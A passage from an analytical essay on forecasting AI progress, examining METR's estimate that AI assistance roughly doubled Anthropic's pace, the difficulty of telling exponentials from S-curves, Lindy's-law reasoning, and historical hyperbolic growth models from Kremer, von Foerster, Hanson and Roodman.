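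The baseline is no more reliable. One reason METR gives for why it might have overestimated the speed-up is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic gained 15.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but only 8.2 points a year from then to Sonnet 4.5. The later pace of 18.5 points a year is 1.2 times the first rate and 2.2 times the second. METR's longer baseline averages over both periods, which is more reasonable than choosing either, but it still covers little more than a year and a half.

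### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A faster pace does not by itself show that AI systems are speeding up AI research. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out one obvious cause. It considers a speed-up surprising without faster compute growth, because research usually has diminishing returns and AI progress has depended on growing compute. For progress to speed up anyway, something else had to increase a great deal, as Anthropic's use of its own models did.

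METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. Infobae gives the share as about 80 percent, with a warning that the number is very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra pace, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the baseline. METR thinks those other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

Staff estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain on their own tasks does not speed up a whole company by as much. In May, METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic risk report, which used a staff survey to argue that the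 risk was low. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and to Anthropic overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had submitted about 100 pages, based on some 15 interviews, records of algorithmic efficiency and the compute used in each area of training. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

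METR's access gives its judgement more weight than an estimate from the public chart, but most of the evidence for the 80 percent figure is not public. METR's team also disagreed about the evidence, and most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment accept the doubling.

### Other explanations

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The slope of the ECI frontier roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster when the company introduced reasoning. Anthropic's models show no such change that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up, one might expect the frontier to be moving at four times its original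 pace, but each company has had only one doubling.

This explanation fits the public scores well, and it is partly consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It explains the whole year less convincingly, because METR also saw AI's share of the speed-up grow, and a training method that arrived once would not obviously produce that growth. OpenAI's models could provide a better test. If coding agents are now speeding up research, those models should show a second break as the company relies more on such agents. Epoch AI's straight line of 14 points a year since September 2024 shows no sign of a second break up to June 2026.

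A one-off jump in model size explains part of the pattern but probably not all of it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with several trend lines and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits quite well. At that pace, progress that used to take two years would take almost 15 months, instead of the 12.6 months implied by the 1.9 estimate. Dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, and took them to be versions of the same underlying models. If that is right, the chart contains fewer independent models than points, and the interval around 1.9 may be too narrow.

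METR's finding on whether compute grew faster than before does not exclude such a jump, because a company could keep total compute on its old trend and still put more of it into one large model. However, the models after Mythos Preview kept improving quickly, which suggests that a jump was not the only cause.

Anthropic's models may also have improved more on the kind of task that benchmarks contain than on other work. METR accepts that the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and the flat WeirdML trend shows that a speed-up on such tasks need not extend even to other programming. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the broader case with records from OpenAI and Google, but it contains little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

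The index could also understate acceleration. According to METR, the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work. Model 2 may be an example. TheZvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress, yet did far better than Mythos Preview on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. TheZvi guesses that Anthropic built it for internal research and did not give it the general skills that raise an index score. METR compared the public and private versions of the risk report that described Model 2 and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

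### Two years of progress in one

The choice of baseline affects one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments. The threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defined in 2025 as the world's most capable model advancing as far in one year as it would have in two at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic measured the advance in effective training compute, which counts both additional computing power and more efficient use of it. It put the earlier average at roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold was about 35², or on the order of 1,000-fold, in one year.

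Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, after reading the assessment and the policy, that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold of two. METR's central estimate is 1.9, just short of the threshold, and its interval extends well to either side. But METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, begins about when Anthropic's, 2018 to 2024, ends. If progress during METR's baseline was 1.5 times as fast as the average during Anthropic's, then 1.9 times the later pace is 2.9 times the earlier one, and the company passed the threshold easily. If progress was a tenth slower than that average, the figure is 1.7 and the company has not reached the threshold. METR's description of its baseline also varies. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote a sentence that equates the past year's progress with that of October 2023 to October 2025, a period that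 starts five months earlier.

The size of a speed-up also depends on whose progress is counted. If Anthropic's rate of progress doubles, the best model in the world is not necessarily improving twice as fast, because part of Anthropic's gain may have gone into overtaking OpenAI. McCandlish has said that the company will publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. If the baseline is a fixed set of past years, nobody can change the result by moving the break, but the capability indices don't go back far enough to supply the baseline in Anthropic's definition. Even with GPT-3.5 added, Epoch AI's series starts in March 2022, four years after that baseline begins.

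## Why early data cannot separate an exponential from an S-curve

Sceptics of rapid AI progress often point out that a rising curve will eventually turn into an S-curve, because nothing can grow exponentially for ever. But a forecast depends on when the curve bends and how high it goes, and measurements taken before the bend contain very little information about either.

### The logistic equation

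The standard S-curve, the logistic curve, is the solution of

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/L),

where r is the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As y approaches L, the term shrinks to zero and growth stops. Written out, the curve is

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − tm))),

where tm is the date of the inflection point, also called the midpoint because y is then at half its ceiling.

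Suppose two logistic curves start at 1 with the same growth rate, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000. When an exponential with the same starting point and growth rate has reached E, a logistic curve with ceiling L has reached L·E/(E + L − 1).

| Pure exponential | Curve with ceiling 100 | Curve with ceiling 10,000 | Gap between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
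| 8 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 6% |
| 16 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 13% |
| 64 | 39 | 64 | 38% |
| 128 | 56 | 126 | 55% |
| 1,024 | 91 | 929 | 90% |

After three doublings the curves differ by 6 percent, although one will end up a hundred times as high as the other. With METR's error bars of about a factor of two, detecting such a gap would take roughly a hundred models measured at that level, even if the errors were independent. The gap reaches a factor of two only when the lower curve passes half its ceiling. This holds for logistic curves generally, because a curve that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling has fallen below its initial exponential by about the same percentage.

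In practice the problem is worse, because the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, r, from the same data. An exponential with a growth rate 3 percent lower also starts at 1 and reaches 7.5 at the same time as the S-curve, and the two never differ by more than 2 percent before then.

All this assumes that the slowdown follows the logistic equation. In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues consider other S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, including one that grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and then begins to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would not reveal the ceiling. Something similar can happen when a new product spreads. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if other people adopt products for different reasons, early sales contain no information about how many of those people will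 eventually buy.

Sometimes forecasters know the ceiling from something other than the early data. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* gives the example of a disease, which cannot infect more people than there are. A forecaster who knows the ceiling can draw the exponential up to it and then estimate how far the real curve will lag behind the exponential. METR's time horizon has no natural limit, so any ceiling has to come from an argument about what might hold AI back, such as the supply of computing power, or from fitting the curve to the data.

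### How S-curve forecasts go wrong

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data and compared the estimated parameters with the true ones. The error in the ceiling was below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence, if the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10 percent. But data that cover half the curve already extend to the inflection point, so this result doesn't help a forecaster predict that point. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, whereas a forecaster has to guess the shape.

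After 22 years of fitting S-curves, Modis warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that such fits are biased towards a low ceiling. He recommended fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later, which he considered within the expected error.

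Sandberg and colleagues describe the same bias in terms of dates. They repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as it spread. Until the true inflection point, around day 20, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the day of the forecast. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so early fits tend towards a ceiling of twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect strong resistance to growth early on. They cite a July 2020 forecast that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak that October, with a total of about 14 million infections. By the time they wrote, the count was already at least ten times as high.

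They also recommend using outside knowledge of the growth rate, but their evidence that this helps is weak. In each of 500 trials, they estimated a ceiling from five noisy points. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they fixed it at its true value. However, they had assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, so an estimate made without any data would have been exactly right.

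Exponential growth may also resume after a visible slowdown. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain with an equation that includes lockdown. In their model, a strict enough lockdown makes the number of active cases peak and fall. A weaker one slows growth for a while, after which cases grow exponentially again at a lower rate than before lockdown. The two outcomes look alike while growth is slowing. Using data up to 29 March 2020, they estimated a 26 percent chance that the measures then in force would bring about a peak and a 74 percent chance that they would only slow the spread.

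Cases did peak around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the estimate was wrong. To test whether poor data caused the uncertainty, Castro and colleagues generated perfect data from their own equations, with a lockdown too weak to stop the epidemic. The range of possible futures was still very wide, and the fit gave the lockdown a 3 percent chance of success.

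### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a logistic curve, a type of S-curve, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had considered this kind of curve and reported that its inflection point would lie far in the future. The paper's fit put that point in the past, on 6 June 2025.

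The two results differ largely because the teams measured the distance between curve and data differently. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves. Predicting zero for a model with a five-minute horizon then adds no more to the total error than missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 4 percent, so the newest models determine nearly the whole curve.

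Repeating the fit with the horizons METR had published for these models gives a curve that doubles about every 87 days before its bend. That is close to METR's rate for 2024 onwards but far too fast for earlier years. Extended backwards, the curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, though METR measured several minutes, and GPT-2 a horizon of less than a millisecond instead of about two seconds.

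METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, which favours fitting in logarithms. Squared error in minutes would be the right choice if the errors were a similar number of minutes for every model. Castro and colleagues fitted their case counts in logarithms for a similar reason, noting that a linear scale would give too much weight to later dates. But a logarithmic fit gives GPT-2's two-second horizon as much influence as GPT-5's two-hour horizon, so it could be slow to show a recent bend.

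The S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The inflection point falls on 6 June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out, so the curve was below roughly 138 minutes at that point and its ceiling must be below about 4.6 hours. The repeated fit gives a ceiling of about 205 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
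| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 4.7 |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the fit and more than two months before the paper appeared. METR measured its time horizon at 4.8 hours on the same task suite as the models in the fit, so the forecast ceiling was already too low on the day of publication.

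The other two horizons come from METR's enlarged suite, on which GPT-5's horizon was 1.55 times as long as before. Raising the ceiling by the same factor brings it to 5.3 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so its horizon might just have fitted under the adjusted ceiling. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, well above that ceiling.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists the paper first among forecasts that predicted a leveling-off too early. The list also includes United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off, and forecasts of solar power.

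Ge and colleagues claimed less than this criticism suggests. Their stated goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Part of their case still holds, because fitting the same kind of curve to METR's data puts the inflection point either in the past or far in the future, depending on the scale of the errors. But the paper also concludes that growth is levelling off or possibly linear, and the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning has an even firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. By the paper's own argument about fragility, a close fit to 15 points is not enough to support that claim.

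### Base models and reasoning

The paper's other model is more interesting, because it includes a reason for the slowdown. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what a base model can do. In simplified notation,

h = c1·B(d)·(1 + c2·R(d)),

where h is the time horizon, d the release date, B the capability of the base model and R that of reasoning, with R equal to zero for models that don't reason. B and R each follow a logistic curve. On this account, base models improved quickly until scaling them up became too expensive, and reasoning then kept overall growth going. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, a year later than the inflection point of the single curve.

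The evidence for S-curves in this model is weak. The typical error in the horizon was about 14 minutes with logistic curves for B and R, compared with 54 minutes when both were exponentials. But with c2 close to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's single exponential, whose error was only 18 minutes. The larger error must therefore come from Ge and colleagues' fitting method, which maximised the probability of the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, rather than from the exponential shape. Ge and colleagues caution that errors from curves fitted by different methods are not fairly comparable. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it, whereas Epoch AI compared its curves by how well they predicted later scores.

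A theorem in the paper describes what happens when several such technologies multiply. It takes k logistic curves with a ceiling of 1 and midpoints at α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2, and considers their product

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Well before its midpoint, each factor grows like e^x. Well after it, the factor is close to 1 and stays there. The theorem follows from multiplying these approximations and bounding the error:

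- Up to x = 0, the product grows like e^(kx).
- Between 0 and kα, it is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²).
- After kα, it lies between 1/4 and 1, so growth is over.

With three technologies and midpoints at 10, 20 and 30, the growth rate is about 3 at first, 2 after the first midpoint, 1 after the next and 0 after the last. Multiplying S-curves together can therefore keep growth going long after the first has levelled off. But the growth rate of this product can only fall, and growth in METR's data was faster after 2024 than before. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because R is zero until reasoning arrives, but for the same reason the theorem doesn't quite describe that model. The theorem also contains no dates, so the claim that AI will level off soon depends entirely on the fit.

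The fitted model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and levels off afterwards, so results from early 2026 could not distinguish the two. Both forecasts were also too low. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 138 minutes, METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives about five and a half hours by April 2026, or a little over eight hours after adjusting for the enlarged task suite. Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by then.

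### Chains of S-curves

If each technology follows its own S-curve, long-run growth depends on whether a new technology arrives before the last one reaches its limit. Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they neared their limits and a better design replaced them. The record then stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step. Someone looking at the record before then would have seen a long rise made of several S-curves, and nothing in the data would have shown that the final S-curve had begun.

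The gaps between successive S-curves determine the overall growth rate. Suppose each new technology multiplies capability tenfold and then levels off. If one arrives every two years, capability doubles every 7.2 months on average. If the next takes six years, the average doubling time over those six years is almost 22 months, even though the gain is still tenfold. A smooth exponential in the past shows that the gaps have so far been short and fairly regular, but without knowing why, we have little reason to expect the next gap to be the same.

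Modis proposed that in a harmonious succession, the new process is 3 percent complete when the old one is about 90 percent complete. For logistic curves with the same growth rate r, this puts the midpoints 5.7/r apart, or about 1.3 times as long as each curve takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. But he derived this rule by requiring that the growth rates of successive curves add up to a regular wave, and he offered it as advice on when to introduce a change, not as a finding that inventions arrive on schedule.

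There is hardly any data on the gaps between the S-curve midpoints of successive AI technologies. Ge and colleagues estimated two midpoints, 562 days apart. Another gap of the same length would put the next technology's midpoint in December 2027, but one gap cannot show whether gaps are regular, and the later midpoint was itself a forecast. Ge and colleagues leave to experts in the field the question of another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

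### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander agrees that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. For someone without that understanding, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, the AI trend was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026, so he would expect another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22 percent, assuming a Pareto distribution, though he admits he doesn't know what that assumption means for AI.

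The figure follows from treating the present as a random moment in the trend's life. Let a be its age and s the time still to come. The share of its life that has already passed, a/(a + s), is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if that share is no greater than a/(a + s), so

P(ends within s years) = 1 − a/(a + s) = s/(a + s).

With a = 7 and s = 2, this is 2/9, or 22 percent. It reaches one half when s equals a, so the median is seven years. The average is infinite because the formula assigns so much probability to extremely long lifetimes.

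Alexander switches between "on average" and "median", which give different forecasts. The formula above is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. For any exponent, the chance of lasting s more years is a/(a + s) raised to that exponent. For the average remaining life to be seven years, the exponent has to be 2. The median is then 2.9 years, and the chance of an end within two years rises to 40 percent.

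The starting date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Alexander's earlier date, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's main date, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 20 months | 55% |

He calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. He also explains that, under the rule, the time until a trend changes shape should be about the time since its last change. METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index both began rising faster in 2024, so counting from that change, the current pace is less than three years old. The next change of shape could also be a further speed-up, so the 55 percent is not necessarily a forecast of a plateau.

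When the rule is applied to reaching a threshold, it partly offsets the effect of choosing which years to fit. At METR's long-run rate, going from 16 hours to a working month takes 665 days, and a seven-year-old trend has a 79 percent chance of lasting that long. At the rate since 2024, it takes 300 days, and a trend that began in January 2024 has a 74 percent chance of lasting that long. The two chances are close because the faster trend needs less time to reach the threshold but has a shorter record.

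The assumption that forecasters observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. Alexander uses the example of a passer-by who finds a sign saying when a geyser last erupted. The passer-by arrives by accident, but people began forecasting from AI trends because those trends had already run for years. They are therefore more likely than a chance visitor to be looking at a late stage, which would make 22 percent too low. Sandberg and colleagues cautiously accept this kind of reasoning for the date of an inflection point when the start is known. They reject it for the height of the curve, because an S-curve spends most of its life near the bottom or the top, so halfway up is the least likely place to be.

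Alexander uses the default to shift the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. This is a fair reply to a sceptic who says only that all exponentials end, since that is equally true one year or thirty years before growth slows. But it doesn't establish that the next technology will arrive in time, because the age of a chain of S-curves measures only how long successors have kept appearing, not what produced them. According to Alexander, forecasters who model the causes of AI progress think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years, mainly by building more data centres, but are unsure whether AI's own contribution to research could then make growth even faster.

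## Growth models in which population and technology speed each other up

If AI systems speed up the research that improves them, their growth could become superexponential. Economists modelled a similar feedback between population and technology long ago. In their models, the starting level affects the forecast date much more than on an exponential curve.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined Malthus's assumption that food limits population with the assumption that more people produce more ideas. He wrote output as A·y^α, where A is the level of technology, y is population, and α is a number below 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is then A·y^(α−1). As in Malthus, population grows when this is above some fixed level m and shrinks when it is below. Population therefore settles where output per person equals m,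 which gives

y = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people, and nobody ends up richer.

Kremer also assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. The growth rate of technology is then g·y, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is g·y/(1−α). Writing a for g/(1−α) gives

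dy/dt = a·y².

In exponential growth, doubling the population doubles the yearly increase. Here it quadruples the yearly increase, so the percentage growth rate doubles too.

### The date of infinity

To solve the equation, divide both sides by y² and integrate from the starting date t0. This gives 1/y0 − 1/y = a·(t − t0), or

y(t) = y0 / (1 − a·y0·(t − t0)).

The denominator reaches zero, and the population infinity, at

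T = t0 + 1/(a·y0).

The growth rate at the start is a·y0, and the time until the curve becomes infinite is 1 divided by that rate. In this model, a population that starts out growing at 2 percent a year would become infinite in 50 years. The table compares this curve with an exponential that also starts at 2 percent.

| Multiple of the starting level | Years on the exponential | Years on the hyperbola |
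|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 25 |
| 10 | 115 | 45 |
| 100 | 230 | 49.5 |

The choice of threshold hardly matters on the hyperbola, because almost all the growth comes just before the end. The starting level matters a great deal. If it is 20 percent higher and a stays the same, the wait is about 17 percent shorter, which is 10 years out of 60 or 167 out of 1,000. On an exponential with a 25-year doubling time, starting 20 percent higher brings every threshold forward by 6.6 years.

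This assumes that the forecaster knows a independently of the population estimates. If a is instead fitted to those estimates, and they are all too low by the same factor, the fitted a is too high by that factor and the two errors cancel.

Kremer estimated *a* from world population figures going back to one million BC. Across his 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with population growth 0.524 percentage points a year faster. The hyperbolas in the table start from different years but all use this value of *a*.

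| Starting year | Population (millions) | Years to infinity | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 170 | 1,123 | 1124 |
| 1000 | 265 | 720 | 1720 |
| 1500 | 425 | 449 | 1949 |
| 1800 | 900 | 212 | 2012 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 63 | 2023 |

If population had followed this hyperbola exactly, every row would give the same date for infinite population. But between AD 1 and 1500, population grew less than half as fast as Kremer's estimate implies, so a forecast that starts early puts that date much too soon.

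In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to respond to better technology. As technology improves faster, population can no longer keep up, so incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Population growth then slows, so Kremer did not expect an infinite population. The model matches what happened, but it did not forecast the slowdown, which had begun some thirty years before Kremer was writing.

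### Friday, 13 November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, did publish a date. Their article in *Science* on 4 November 1960 had the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted a growth equation to 24 estimates of world population between AD 0 and 1958, and the best fit was almost exactly Kremer's later equation. Its solution was

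N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the world population and t the year. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports that they gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

Von Foerster thought that people, unlike other animals, could cooperate to overcome the limits Malthus described, so a larger population might grow even faster. The article's best-known line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". The article proposed halving the birth rate. Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

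For three decades the critics looked wrong. Follow-ups in *Science*, which Umpleby lists on his website, had titles such as "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The table compares the curve with Kremer's population figures, and its last two columns give yearly growth over the following decade.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth needed to follow the curve | Actual growth |
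|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | | |

The growth rate of the world population peaked in about 1963, but on the curve it keeps rising. In the 1980s the actual rate was well below the curve's, yet the population stayed above the curve until about 1993 because it was already 13 percent above it by 1970. Anyone who checked only the population would have noticed the forecast's failure about a decade late. For mid-2024 the curve gave 76 billion people, while the United Nations estimated 8.2 billion.

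Population stopped following the curve because birth rates fell. The global birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level. IBTimes UK attributes the fall to easier access to contraception, more education and employment for women, the growth of cities and changes in the families people wanted.

Even the data from before 1960 were consistent with other doomsday dates. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a curve with a doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. In Kremer's figures, population grew 18-fold between AD 1 and 1960. The 2100 curve comes closer to this, at 24-fold, than von Foerster's, at 29-fold. But von Foerster's curve matches the 3.4-fold growth between 1800 and 1960, while the 2100 curve gives only 2.4-fold. So the date depends partly on which centuries the forecaster most wants to match.

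### What people wrote when the date came

As the date approached, *Science* published a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he says the hyperbola was more accurate than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. He thinks von Foerster mistakenly treated the conditions of his own time as permanent. Birchenall adds that an observer in 200 BC who extrapolated from Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

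*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) objects that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday date. Rocha discussed von Foerster's article with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek argument against extrapolation. Von Foerster expected society or nature to develop a "people-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, and wanted people to act before nature did.

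The historical record is less clear about whether the article was a warning against extrapolation. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes how von Foerster defended the article in earnest against his critics and then never wrote about human population again. MacEachern also found in von Foerster's papers that von Foerster had prepared a withering reply to one letter before *Science* told him it was a joke. Many readers did not take the article as a warning, and textbooks cited the equation at face value into the 1980s.

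Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), published on that date, says that the world's population would have approached infinity if it had kept growing at its 1960 rate. This confuses hyperbolic with exponential growth. At a constant 2 percent a year, the population would have reached between 11 and 12 billion by then.

The newspaper also reproduced a social media post that said the article's forecast "helped prove itself wrong", because birth rates fell by about half, as von Foerster had recommended. But the post gives no evidence that the article contributed to the fall, and contraception, schooling and urban life would have lowered birth rates anyway.

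### Hanson's growth modes

Growth can also speed up in a few large steps and be exponential between them. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted this pattern to two million years of estimated world output. He found three modes: hunting, in which output doubled every 224,000 years; farming, in which it doubled every 909 years; and industry, in which it doubles every 6.3 years.

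Output grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, output will double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson said the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear within a century.

The forecast rests on only two transitions and on a debatable estimate of how fast the current mode grows. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Actual growth is about 3 percent a year, which doubles the economy in 23 years. With that starting point, the same factors give a next doubling time of one to two months.

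The forecast depends even more on the number of modes. Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials also fitted the data well. If a period of expanding trade counts as a separate mode between farming and industry, and the two steps are equally large, each step speeds up growth by a factor of 12 instead of 144. If the next step is the same size, output will double about every six months instead of every 16 days.

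To predict when the next growth mode will begin, a forecaster has to assume how long each mode lasts. Hanson measured this in doublings of output. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings if it began two million years ago, but about 4.4 if it began one million years ago, when the earlier output series he built on starts. If industry lasts as many doublings as hunting did, the choice of starting date moves the end of the industrial mode by 28 years at Hanson's doubling time, or by about a century at the economy's actual pace. The economic record doesn't show when hunting began as a mode, because that depends on which of our ancestors count as having an economy.

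### Roodman's random hyperbola

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to a smooth acceleration but added chance. In a more general form of Kremer's equation, the growth rate is proportional to y^B instead of y, and the wait until infinity is

1 / (B × current growth rate).

The time to reach infinity depends as much on the exponent B as on the growth rate. Output growing at 3 percent a year would reach infinity in 33 years if B is 1 and in 67 years if B is 0.5. Kremer considered an extreme case in which inventions do not build on one another, so each adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a percentage. That reduces B for population to about two thirds, so a population growing at 2 percent a year would reach infinity in 75 years instead of 50.

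In Roodman's model, random shocks push growth up or down at every moment. Their effects last, because a century of fast growth leaves a larger economy at the start of the next. The model therefore gives a range of dates at which output could become infinite. When the model is fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the median date is 2047.

Roodman concluded that the feedback behind past growth makes the world economy unstable in the long run, not that the economy will literally become infinite. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up to his model, the same feedback could also produce a collapse.

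Leaving out early data can move the date of infinity in either direction. On a simple hyperbola, two observations are enough to fix the date:

T = (y2·t2 − y1·t1) / (y2 − y1).

If the later observation is Kremer's population figure for 1960, the curve reaches infinity in 1976 when the earlier observation is from 10,000 BC, 2077 when it is from AD 1, 2035 when it is from 1500, and 2028 when it is from 1800. Roodman's method uses all the observations and allows for shocks, so his dates should vary less. But averaging over many observations helps only if the same feedback operated throughout the period.

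### Davidson and the missing link

That feedback broke down in the twentieth century. Richer people no longer had more children, so better technology stopped leading to more inventors. An essay read aloud on the SSC Podcast (2019) retells von Foerster's story as one in which falling birth rates cancelled a singularity.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, examines whether AI could restore the link. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing at least 30 percent a year, which doubles it every 2.6 years. If AI systems could do nearly all the work that people do, including research, a growing economy could expand its workforce by building more of them, without waiting for the human population to grow.

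A simplified version shows how the loop would close. Let L be the number of AI workers, A the output of each, and s the share of output that goes into building more of them, with the cost of a worker as the unit of output. Then

dL/dt = s·A·L.

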